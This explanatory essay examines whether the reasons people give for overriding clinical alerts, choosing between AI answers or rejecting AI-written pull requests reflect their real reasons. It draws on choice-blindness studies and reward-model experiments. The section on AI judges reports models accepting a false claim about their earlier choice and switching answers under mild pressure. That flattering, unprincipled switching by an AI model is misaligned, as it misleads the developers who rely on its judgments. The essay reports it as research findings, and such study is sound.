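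In 90% of all the alerts, the drug ordered was a relative of the listed allergen, sometimes a distant one, so prescribers may have had a good reason to override even when the patient was new to the drug. They may also have been overriding nearly every allergy alert regardless. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason. Both explanations can be true. Either way, an earlier dose in the chart is much better evidence that the override was reasonable than of why it happened.

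The drug log shows only that the patient received a dose. The researchers assumed that the patient tolerated it and didn't look for reactions. Prescribers later ordered the same drug again for 79% of these patients, which is reassuring, though a prescriber who overrides almost every alert might have reordered it even after a reaction.

### The same words on a different alert

Reviewers judge some kinds of override appropriate far more often than others. In one inpatient study listed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, they judged appropriate 98% of overrides for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 62% for drug-interaction alerts. In other studies in the review, the figure was as low as 14% for alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients.

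The review's summary gives a range of 0% to 95% for interaction alerts, but the highest figure for interactions in its own table is 84%, and the zero comes from the 15 intensive care overrides labelled "Inaccurate warning". The rates still vary widely. For alerts about kidney function, two intensive care studies found 27% and 87.5%. Differences like these come from the patients, the reviewers' criteria and which alerts a hospital has switched on, so a developer can't be very confident that another hospital's rate will apply.

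In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined 250 cases in which physicians and nurse practitioners at the same 36 Boston practices overrode a kidney alert. The most common reason, given in 180 cases, was "patient has tolerated this drug in the past". Reviewers judged only 58 of those 180 overrides (32%) appropriate.

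The claim was probably true in most of the 180 cases, at least in that the patient had taken the drug before, because about four in five of the 250 prescriptions were renewals. But the kidneys clear many drugs from the body, and these drugs can build up as the kidneys weaken. A patient who did well on metformin, a diabetes drug, when last year's blood tests were better may not be safe on the same dose now. Earlier tolerance is directly relevant to an allergy, because if the patient has taken the drug for months without a rash, the entry in the allergy list is likely to be wrong.

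"Tolerated before" is strong support for overriding an allergy alert but weak support for overriding a kidney alert, though the wording is nearly the same and the reason may be true in both cases. A model given the reason but not the type of alert would have to treat the two cases alike.

### Appropriate overrides and accurate reasons

The link between an override's appropriateness and the accuracy of its stated reason depends partly on how researchers define the two. For new prescriptions, Slight and colleagues counted an allergy override as appropriate if they could verify the prescriber's reason in the chart, and they could do so for 193 of 200 inpatient overrides. Under that rule, an override with a false reason can't count as appropriate. The three outpatient overrides they classed as inappropriate had "other" as the reason, with no text and no explanation in the chart. Appropriateness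 and accuracy also nearly coincide for "Inaccurate warning", because the reviewers mainly judged whether the alert was right.

When the override and the reason get separate verdicts, all four combinations turn up.

| | Accurate reason | Inaccurate reason |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate override | A prescriber orders potassium chloride in saline and picks "Inaccurate warning". The alert had matched the saline to an entry about heparin. | A prescriber goes ahead with an acceptable pair of drugs and picks "Will monitor as recommended", but nobody orders the test in time. |
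| Inappropriate override | A prescriber renews metformin and picks "Patient has tolerated this drug in the past". That is true, but the patient's kidneys are now too weak for it. | A prescriber orders haloperidol with octreotide and picks "Inaccurate warning". The alert about the heart's rhythm was correct. |

The metformin case is a typical example built from the counts in Cho and colleagues' paper, which doesn't describe individual patients. The other three cases come from the studies of interaction alerts and of "Inaccurate warning".

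An override in which the doctor promised to monitor the patient but didn't may not fully belong in the top row. The Boston reviewers called such an override appropriate because the drug pair passed their screen, and left the missing test to the next stage. But many of these pairs are arguably acceptable only if someone monitors the patient. On that view, a doctor who combines warfarin and the antibiotic on Monday and never orders the INR test has made a good decision that becomes poor care by the end of the week. The reviewers' approach makes sense for judging the choice of drug, but a judgment of the treatment as a whole should also count the missing test.

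Checking only whether the stated reason is true would not remove the metformin case from a dataset. The patient did take the drug without trouble, so the case would pass the check, and the training data would contain a bad decision with a true explanation.

Nobody knows how many overrides fall into each cell. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers patient charts for only the 338 appropriate overrides, so it cannot show whether prescribers kept their promises after the 158 inappropriate ones. They might have been more or less careful with those patients. Cho and colleagues assessed the overrides but did not report a separate judgment of each reason. They note that evidence of earlier tolerance was sometimes hard to find in the chart, for both appropriate and inappropriate overrides.

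### How far the chart can be trusted

All of these figures depend on people who read charts, and they don't always agree. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse assess 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department. They considered 92% of the physicians' responses appropriate, but their agreement on this was only fair, with a kappa of 0.28. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

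κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa of 0.28 is low partly because reviewers approve most cases. Two reviewers who each approve 92% of cases at random will agree on about 85% of them, so a kappa of 0.28 still corresponds to agreement on about 89%. But most of this agreement is on easy cases. When few responses are inappropriate, reviewers can agree nearly all the time and still flag different ones as inappropriate.

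The American studies report much higher kappas, mostly between 0.76 and 0.93, perhaps because their criteria left less to judgement. High agreement shows that reviewers applied the same rule, though the rule may be debatable, as with the interaction alerts in intensive care. Some evidence links the verdicts to patient harm, as Masud and colleagues cite research in which overrides judged inappropriate went with a sixfold higher risk of harm from a drug.

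The Seoul study also casts doubt on whether computer logs correctly show when an override took place. The alerts were lines of text, which physicians could ignore without clicking anything. According to the log, physicians had overridden 200 of the 382 alerts and heeded the other 182. The reviewers counted 355 overrides, because many physicians had dropped an order and then placed the same one again within 48 hours. By this stricter count, at least 155 of the 182 "heeded" alerts were overrides. Park and colleagues had deliberately picked alerts that physicians often override, so the proportion would be lower elsewhere. Still, a preference label taken straight from such a log would have recorded agreement where the physician disagreed.

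Patient charts are also incomplete. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* describes a manual check of 65 overridden alerts, in which the chart and the extracted data matched for only 88% because some alerts were missing from the chart. A doctor who phones a patient to ask about dizziness, or who halves a dose in conversation, may leave no record of it either. Missing entries make people look less truthful than they are, while the loose tests for tolerance and for potential reasons make them look more truthful.

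The 62 prescribers in the Boston interaction study were the most frequent overriders, who might be unusually careless. This probably matters less than it might seem, because the kidney study found only a small difference between frequent overriders and the rest. Cho and colleagues judged 28% of the frequent overriders' overrides appropriate, compared with 32% for the others. However, they did not directly measure whether frequent overriders break more promises.

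A bigger worry is that much of the evidence comes from one hospital network. The Boston studies of interactions, allergies and kidney function all used the network's alerts from between 2009 and 2011, on software it had built itself. The 36% figure for monitoring may well be different in a hospital where choosing "will monitor" brings up a ready-made order for the test.

Better records wouldn't show whether a doctor's stated reason actually led to the decision. If a doctor clicks "already tolerated" at random and happens to be right, the chart looks the same as if the doctor had considered the patient's history. Comparing large groups reveals a little more. Alabama prescribers, for example, overrode alerts just as often when no earlier dose was on record as when one was. But such comparisons can't identify which prescribers had an earlier dose in mind.

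## Why reviewers give reasons that did not drive the decision

A doctor can give a false reason for an override without lying. Psychologists have shown that people will confidently explain a choice by citing something that did not influence it. They disagree about how often this happens and whether it applies to experts who decide from facts they have just looked up.

### Guessing at one's own reasons

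In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Some may have denied it to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge, but no difference in quality could have been the true reason.

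Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people explain a choice, they work out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs rather than remembering how they decided. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't there.

If that is right, an outsider should be able to guess people's reasons about as accurately as people can report their own. Nisbett and a colleague tested this by having women read a file on a job applicant. Five details varied between readers, including whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed the effects from brief descriptions of the details.

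For ratings of intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated with the real effects at 0.94 and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable the applicant was, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did no better. Readers and outsiders agreed closely whether they were right or wrong. Nisbett and Wilson therefore count a correct report as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's prediction.

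Many override reasons would be weak evidence of what the doctor was thinking, because someone else could have guessed them. A colleague who knew only that a doctor had prescribed warfarin with an antibiotic could guess "will monitor" or "benefit outweighs risk". The colleague couldn't have guessed "Her INR was low on Monday", so that reason is better evidence, although the doctor may have looked up the result after deciding.

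The theory also predicts which influences people will leave out. They don't mention an item's position because it seems an implausible cause, and they rarely think of context or of things that didn't happen. A doctor may override an alert partly because it is the ninth that morning, or because none of her patients has ever bled on this drug combination, without mentioning either.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

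The stockings study shows a pattern across a group, but it can't show how position affected any one shopper. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) caught individuals giving reasons that couldn't be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They used a card trick on three of the pairs.

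1. The experimenter held up the two photographs, with a card showing the opposite face hidden behind them.
2. The participant pointed to the preferred face.
3. The experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original photograph with his sleeve.
4. The participant picked up the face they had rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they mentioned only afterwards are included. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features couldn't have been the reason for the choice. Others described the original face, for example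 by praising a smile when the woman on the card looked solemn. Many were too general to match to either face.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the trick for people who compare AI answers. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, each read 20 prompts with two AI answers per prompt and selected the better one. On ten trials, they then had to justify their choice on a page that showed only one answer, under a heading saying they had selected it. On four of those ten, it was the answer they had rejected. The page didn't label the answer A or B, so participants had to rely on memory to notice the swap.

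The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and let 182 pass, which is the 91% in the paper's abstract. Thirty-nine of the 50 annotators never objected. Several language models sorted the justifications by which answer each one seemed to describe, and Wu reports a manual check of the results.

| What the justification did | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
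| Described the original choice | 69 (34.5%) | Praised detail about Columbus's aims that only the original answer had |
| Described the swapped-in answer | 42 (21%) | Praised a list of steps that only the swapped-in answer had |
| Too vague to trace | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

Only the 42 justifications that described the swapped-in answer are clear cases of made-up reasons, so the 91% is not a rate of made-up reasons. The category boundaries are also approximate, since a second review reclassified 13 justifications. In one clear case, an annotator had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the swapped-in answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

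Many people seem to have remembered why they made their original choice, since 69 justifications described it. They may have worked out a reason while choosing and typed it without reading the new page carefully, or noticed the swap and not bothered to object. In normal annotation, which involves no swap, such reasons would probably be worth keeping.

The experiment also doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the annotators made their choices before the swap. Wu offers separate evidence that the labels are unreliable. The annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. That is worrying, but when two people disagree, it doesn't show that either would choose differently on another day.

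#### Noticing without saying so

Someone who lets a swap pass may still have noticed it. Nine of Wu's annotators never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues looked for this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture on eight of 30 trials. The participants objected to 56% of the swaps. After being told about the trick, they could identify more than 80% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened during swaps they didn't mention.

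Ten participants never objected. Eight of them said they had given reasons for the swapped-in pictures, and nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. They seem to have knowingly played along. Grassi and colleagues made the swaps easier to notice by including more of them and giving participants five seconds to look at each picture, so Wu's annotators may have noticed a smaller share. But whether people object is clearly a poor measure of whether they noticed a swap.

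People can miss a change to their choice and still remember the original. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, altered people's ratings of faces by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed about 41% of the changes, but when they later tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3% of trials.

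### AI judges

Developers often use language models as judges in place of human annotators, so Wu gave fifteen models a similar test. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. Wu then calmly but falsely told the model that it had preferred the other answer, and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%.

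This test was easier than the human one because the model's first reply was still in the conversation. Wu therefore repeated the test with a first reply that gave the choice but no explanation. Four models became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model became less likely to accept it, and six still almost never accepted it. The abstract's "surge from near-zero to over 50%" fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the typical model.

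Most of the models switched answers under mild pressure. Wu correctly reminded them of their choice, but then called the other answer much better and asked them to reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable data, the median switched in 91.4% of trials. A model may therefore correctly identify its own choice and still justify the opposite one a moment later. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

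### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu's third experiment tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took about 160,000 pairs from a public dataset, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained two kinds of reward model on the results, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

The models' accuracy is how often they gave the human-preferred answer in a test pair the higher score, and their margin is the average difference between the two scores. Wu fitted the margin m at swap rate s with the curve

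m(s) = m₀ / (1 + e^(k(s − s₅₀))),

where m₀ is the margin with no swaps, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and s₅₀ is the swap rate at which half of m₀ is left. This rate was 16.3% for the small model and 32.6% for the larger one. The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps and 4.5 points at 30%, then dropped to chance at 50%.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a good part of this pattern, which Wu describes as damage that accuracy hides. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer a to answer b. A reward model that fits their choices exactly will score a about 2.2 points higher. If someone then swaps 20% of the labels at random, the share of records favouring a falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the gap shrinks by about half, to 1.05 points, with a still ahead. A smaller gap is the correct response to noisier labels and doesn't mean the model has lost half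 of what it learned.

Swapping labels did some real damage. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from the clean model, and with 30% swapped, about 20%. It also relied more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at 30% swaps. At 50%, the labels contained no information about quality, yet the model still tended to rank longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.39, which isn't directly comparable with the other two figures).

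It also mattered which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, but swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This worries Wu, because people should be easiest to mislead about close calls. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from the AI judges, and Wu reports no such comparison for the human annotators.

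Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the clean reward model. Picking with the clean model raised this score by 0.335, while picking with the 50% model did no better than picking at random. The noisy models' own scores for their picks rose with the number of answers, which Wu calls an illusion of optimization. But this would happen with any scorer, because the best score among 64 answers can't be lower than the best among eight of them.

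These results show what swapped labels do, but not that choice blindness produces them at such rates.

### Preferences that may not exist

A reason can't have driven a preference the reviewer never had. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where it means an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant.

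In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The annotator could surely have written a reason for any of these scores, though it is hard to imagine a good one. The researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

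Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. The abstract describes the 13 points as an effect of filtering, but they are the gap between the two halves. Filtering therefore makes the dataset stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. An annotator who rates nearly everything 100 will rarely be inconsistent, which may explain part of the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

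### When people do know their reasons

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended people's accounts of their own thinking, within limits. They argued that people can report what they paid attention to, especially while it is still in short-term memory. When asked about something they never attended to, people have to infer an answer, which may be wrong. It is therefore best to ask during the task or immediately after it, and to ask about that particular occasion.

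The wording of the question also matters. If someone solving a puzzle mentions an intermediate goal without prompting, that is good evidence that they used it. A "yes" to "Did you use this goal?" is much weaker evidence, because they could say yes without remembering anything. Ericsson and Simon had the same worry about fixed lists of answers, which may not match how the person was thinking, and the researcher can't tell from the response when they don't. A menu of override reasons has this weakness, though the doctor sees it at the right moment. A typed comment is better evidence, unless the doctor overrides from habit, because people remember little about practised steps that they could report.

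Under good conditions, the reasons people report can be very consistent with their behaviour. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people's reasons matched where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But these people were consciously looking for a rule, which makes a reason easier to report than when someone simply prefers one answer.

Ericsson and Simon also argued that many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's studies could not be answered from memory. Someone who read that the job applicant had spilled coffee can't remember how she would have rated the applicant without the spill. The objection is weaker for the stocking study, because the interviewers asked about a specific choice as soon as the shopper had made it. Still, Ericsson and Simon would expect the shoppers to fail to report an influence they had never noticed, so they agree with Nisbett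 and Wilson on this point.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) is a harsher critique, which calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that cues about what the experimenters wanted could explain their data. It also objects to using outsiders' guesses as evidence against self-knowledge. This objection has force. A woman who dislikes a man because he hit her knows her reason, even though any stranger could guess it. Other critics reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and concluded that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

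Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to identify the real cause of their judgments correctly when that cause is noticeable and plausible. They noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could report, at least roughly, how much weight they gave to different facts, and attributed this to formal training in what to look for. A doctor who rejects a drug because of a potassium result is in a similar position, because she has seen the number, she learned in training that it matters, and somebody else can check it.

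Wu's annotators were judging unfamiliar text on subjects that may not have interested them, so their 91% shouldn't be applied to a doctor. But doctors also learn respectable explanations in their training that would fit almost any override, and a doctor who acted on impulse could easily believe one of them.

### When explaining changes the judgment

Asking for a reason can also change the decision it is supposed to explain. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who hadn't. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the analysis may have drawn the students' attention to features that stood out but had little to do with quality.

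A changed judgment isn't always worse, and Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that it might be better informed. A doctor who has to justify combining two drugs may remember a risk she had overlooked, whereas someone tasting jam has few such facts to recall. Still, the result complicates the idea of an operative reason. If an annotator must write an explanation before choosing, a reason that occurs to them only because of the request may decide the choice. That reason is operative, but without the request the annotator might have chosen the other answer. A doctor asked for a reason after clicking "override" has less opportunity to change her mind, though she can still cancel the order.

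### Confabulation, strategy and form-filling

Suppose a doctor overrides the warfarin alert because she is running late, and picks "Patient tolerated before" as her reason. She may sincerely believe that the patient's history persuaded her, which would be confabulation. She may know that it didn't, but choose an answer that will satisfy the pharmacist or look good in court, which would be strategic justification. Or she may have clicked the nearest option just to close the window, without meaning it as a claim, which would be form-filling.

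The record is the same in each case, but a colleague who talked to the doctor privately might be able to tell the cases apart. The confabulating doctor would repeat her reason, the strategic one might admit she was in a hurry, and the one who was filling in a form might not remember what she clicked.

Clinical studies provide the best evidence that reviewers sometimes enter a reason just to complete the form. One entry was "Gjgfh", which explains nothing, and a doctor who answers a drug interaction alert with "Patient is NOT Pregnant" probably hasn't read the options. Some physicians in Alabama told researchers that they pick meaningless reasons.

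Doctors plausibly give some reasons to protect themselves, since a recorded reason may matter in a malpractice case. But a patient's chart can't show what the doctor was thinking. A doctor who chose "will monitor" and ordered no test may have been protecting herself or clicking without reading. She may also have meant to order the test and forgotten, in which case the reason was honest when she gave it.

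Chart reviews can't detect sincere confabulation either, because a chart doesn't record what caused the decision. To detect it, researchers would have to either influence the decision without the doctor noticing, as the position of the stockings influenced the shoppers, or secretly swap the doctor's choice, and then ask for the reason. The swap might also serve as an audit. None of the clinical studies of overrides described here used either method, so they give no estimate of how many override reasons are sincere but wrong.

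## What people write when they reject the output of an AI system

People often don't say why they reject an AI system's code, answers or predictions. Developers give reasons only slightly more often when they reject each other's work, so this may have little to do with AI.

### Pull requests from coding agents

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which the project's maintainers can merge or close. Coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and write code with little supervision, now submit many pull requests. A maintainer who closes one can add a comment but doesn't have to.

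Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions under 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from human developers. They found no explanation for the rejection in 69.0% of the agents' pull requests and 62.4% of the humans'. With only 109 human cases, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so this is weak evidence that maintainers explain rejections less often to agents than to people.

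Other estimates are lower. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that 59 of 92 rejected pull requests from the agent Claude Code (64%) had no explanation. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) found no clear reason for 151 of 306 rejected bug fixes (49%). In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejections and classed 228 (38%) as closed without meaningful human involvement.

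The estimates differ partly because some researchers were more willing to infer a reason. Ehsani and colleagues attributed 99 rejections to failed builds or tests, although reviewers only sometimes mentioned the failure. A failed test is a good reason to close a pull request, but the maintainer may have closed it for another reason without looking at the test. Adding these 99 to the 228 would raise the unexplained share to 58% of the 562 pull requests that were still online. Reasons are also hard to infer consistently. Two members of Abujadallah's team independently labelled the same 306 bug fixes and disagreed on 93.

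The three 2026 studies all drew on the same collection, AIDev, so they don't independently confirm each other. AIDev covers the first seven months of 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then, so complaints about broken code may be rarer now.

#### Reasons that no reviewer wrote

Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for about half of the rejected pull requests from the agent Devin, compared with more than 80% for Codex, Copilot and Cursor. Another 32% of Devin's rejections were for inactivity. Devin can close its own pull requests when nobody responds, and leaves the comment "Closing due to inactivity for more than 7 days". If the inactivity rejections count as unexplained, Devin's figure is 82%, and its reviewers give reasons about as rarely as the other three agents' reviewers do.

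Abujadallah and colleagues quote the same sentence as their example of inactivity, the most common reason they identified, which accounts for 53 of the 306 rejected bug fixes. Another 151 had no clear reason, so two-thirds of the rejections include no human judgment of the fix. Only another 53 (17%) were rejected because of the change itself, for reasons such as an incorrect fix, a wrong approach or a failed test. In most of the rest, the agent's service had failed or another pull request had replaced the rejected one.

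A true and specific reason can show that a rejection is useless as a preference label. Maintainers closed 142 of the pull requests in Ehsani and colleagues' sample because another pull request already did the same work, so the rejected code may have been fine. One developer closed a pull request with the comment "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this", and presumably never meant to merge it.

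Few reviewers said that they distrusted AI. Nakashima and colleagues found this reason in one of the 545 agent pull requests, though one project owner threatened to "name and shame" such contributions with a "SLOP" badge. They list distrust among seven reasons that they found only for agents, but they read five times as many pull requests from agents as from humans, and they found several of the seven only once or twice. Distrust may be more common than the comments indicate, because a maintainer who dislikes AI-written code can close a pull request without commenting.

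For medication overrides, a pharmacist could often find a potential reason in the patient's notes. Scanning code for faults may be a less reliable way to find why a pull request was rejected. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports the results of running a tool that flags common vulnerabilities on 675 pull requests. By our sum of the paper's figures for the five agents, the tool flagged new weaknesses in 14% of the accepted pull requests and 13% of the rejected ones. Such a scan misses many faults, but a developer who took its warnings as the reason for rejection would usually be guessing.

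### Complaints to chatbots

A chatbot user who dislikes an answer has good reason to explain the problem if they want a better one. A user who writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" has given a usable critique without meaning to.

Most follow-up messages give no explicit feedback on the previous answer. *WildReward* (2026) describes a sample of 10,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, in which about 82% gave none and 17% were negative, for instance because they pointed out an error. Most of the 82% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

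Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found far more feedback. In their WildChat conversations, 30 of 34 second user messages contained some. They defined feedback broadly, counting a rephrased request or a request for missing information as negative feedback. A user who asks "Can you explain step three?" could be complaining about an unclear answer or showing interest in a good one. With only 34 conversations, their WildChat sample may also have been unusual.

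These messages are hard for both people and models to classify. Two annotators who sorted them into six types agreed with a kappa of 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, classified 49% correctly. Current models would probably do better, but like the annotators, they have no access to what the user was thinking.

Complaints can also be unfair. *WildReward* mentions users who criticise a model for correctly refusing a sensitive request. Conversely, Liu and colleagues found users praising models for answering requests the models should have refused. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers Liu and colleagues sampled, so they can't explain most complaints.

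Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of a complaint helps. They took requests that had drawn complaints and had a stronger model answer each one twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint 48% of the time when it could also see the complaint, and 19% when it couldn't. The stronger model may have fixed many of the problems without seeing the complaint. Some complaints also add a wish that wasn't in the original request, and an answer that meets that wish can look odd to a judge that hasn't seen the complaint. When the researchers trained models on the stronger model's answers, including the complaint's content helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

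### Explanations from paid annotators

Paying people for feedback doesn't guarantee that they write anything useful. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to help train a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000. In active learning, the model selects the cases where its predictions are least certain, and a person labels them. One group also saw a chart of how much each fact, such as age or occupation, contributed to the prediction. They rated this explanation and could add a comment.

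The group wrote 258 comments in 480 trials. About 45% of the comments (116) had too little information to use, often because the workers only said that they agreed or disagreed with the model. Usable comments therefore came from at most 30% of the trials. In 81 of the 142 usable comments, workers asked for a fact to be given more or less weight, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". In another 28, they asked to remove or add a fact or reverse its effect. The experiment was small, and the workers had no stake in the model, so the 45% is only a rough early figure.

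Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, but later studies suggest that the figure depends heavily on the instructions. In Wu's choice blindness experiment, about a third of the justifications were too vague to trace. Stricter instructions produce fuller justifications. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected 24,698 justifications, averaging about four sentences each, from annotators who compared two AI answers. About half contained the word "because", though a sentence can give a reason without it.

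#### How NVIDIA collected the HelpSteer3 critiques

The chipmaker NVIDIA released HelpSteer3, a public dataset of critiques, and its researchers used it to train models to criticise and revise answers. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, which involved more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries.

1. Three to five annotators read a conversation and two answers from different AI models. Those judging science or code needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience as a software engineer.
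2. For each answer, they wrote a critique of 50 to 250 words in English. It had to open with "The response is", followed by "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" and then "helpful". They could check facts online but couldn't use a language model.
3. The researchers kept the three critiques whose ratings agreed most. If even these differed too much, for example from "slightly" to "perfectly", they dropped the answer.
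4. Other annotators revised some of the answers according to the critiques and summarised their changes.
5. A language model compared each summary with the critiques, and the researchers removed any critique that the editor seemed to have ignored from the data used to train the editing model.

This process produced critiques of 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461. The agreement check in step 3 compares the ratings, not the claims in the text. If three annotators all miss the same false date, all three critiques pass, while a lone annotator who spots it may look like an outlier. Wang and colleagues defend the filter by saying that the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. That may be true of most outliers, but the filter could still miss errors that only a careful reader would catch.

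The editing stage tested the critiques more rigorously because editors had to act on them. Many editors initially disagreed with the critiques and made their own changes. The researchers checked samples of these disputes and found that the critics were right much more often than the editors, though they give no figures. They suspect that editors were reluctant to accept criticism that required a lot of rewriting. The editors' own changes shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the critiques barely changed the length.

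One answer explained "tourism marriage" in eight numbered points. A critic wrote that the point about "unique experiences" was too generic to need its own entry, and an editor who followed the critique deleted the point. Another annotator called the answer "perfectly helpful" and reached the required length by describing its contents. A minimum length rules out empty critiques but probably encourages padding like this. Critiques of answers in languages other than English averaged 339 characters, or perhaps 55 to 60 words, just above the minimum. Wang and colleagues think the non-English prompts were simpler and gave annotators less to write about.

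### The question and the writer's habits

The reasons reviewers give also depend on what they are responding to. Ghai and colleagues showed another group of workers the model's prediction without the chart. Most of this group's comments were about the person's job, such as "Craft repair likely doesn't pay more than 80000." Workers who saw the chart commented on a wider range of facts, including marital status and age. This difference may have come from the facts listed in the chart rather than from different beliefs about income.

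Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had annotators score single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same answers. The scores disagreed with the direct choice in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of this is noise, because annotators often disagree even when they answer the same question. Equal scores also counted as a mismatch whenever annotators preferred one answer in the direct choice. But annotators also favoured denser answers when scoring them one at a time and more accurate answers when comparing them. A developer who asked "Why did you give it a 6?" could therefore get a different reason from one who asked "Why is it better than the other?"

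Instructions can also lead reviewers to describe the answer instead of their reaction to it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion dataset in which annotators compared two answers and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. The guidelines banned vague statements and the first person. An annotator who thought "I lost patience halfway through" would have to write something like "@Response 2 contains unnecessary detail".

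In the earlier HelpSteer2 study, 90.1% of annotators' justifications mentioned qualities close to those in their guidelines, and only 5.9% mentioned style, such as friendliness or humour. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guidance worked, but it may have affected only what annotators wrote, not which answers they preferred. The same annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, but if position did matter, the annotators would be unlikely to mention it, just as the shoppers who compared identical stockings did not.

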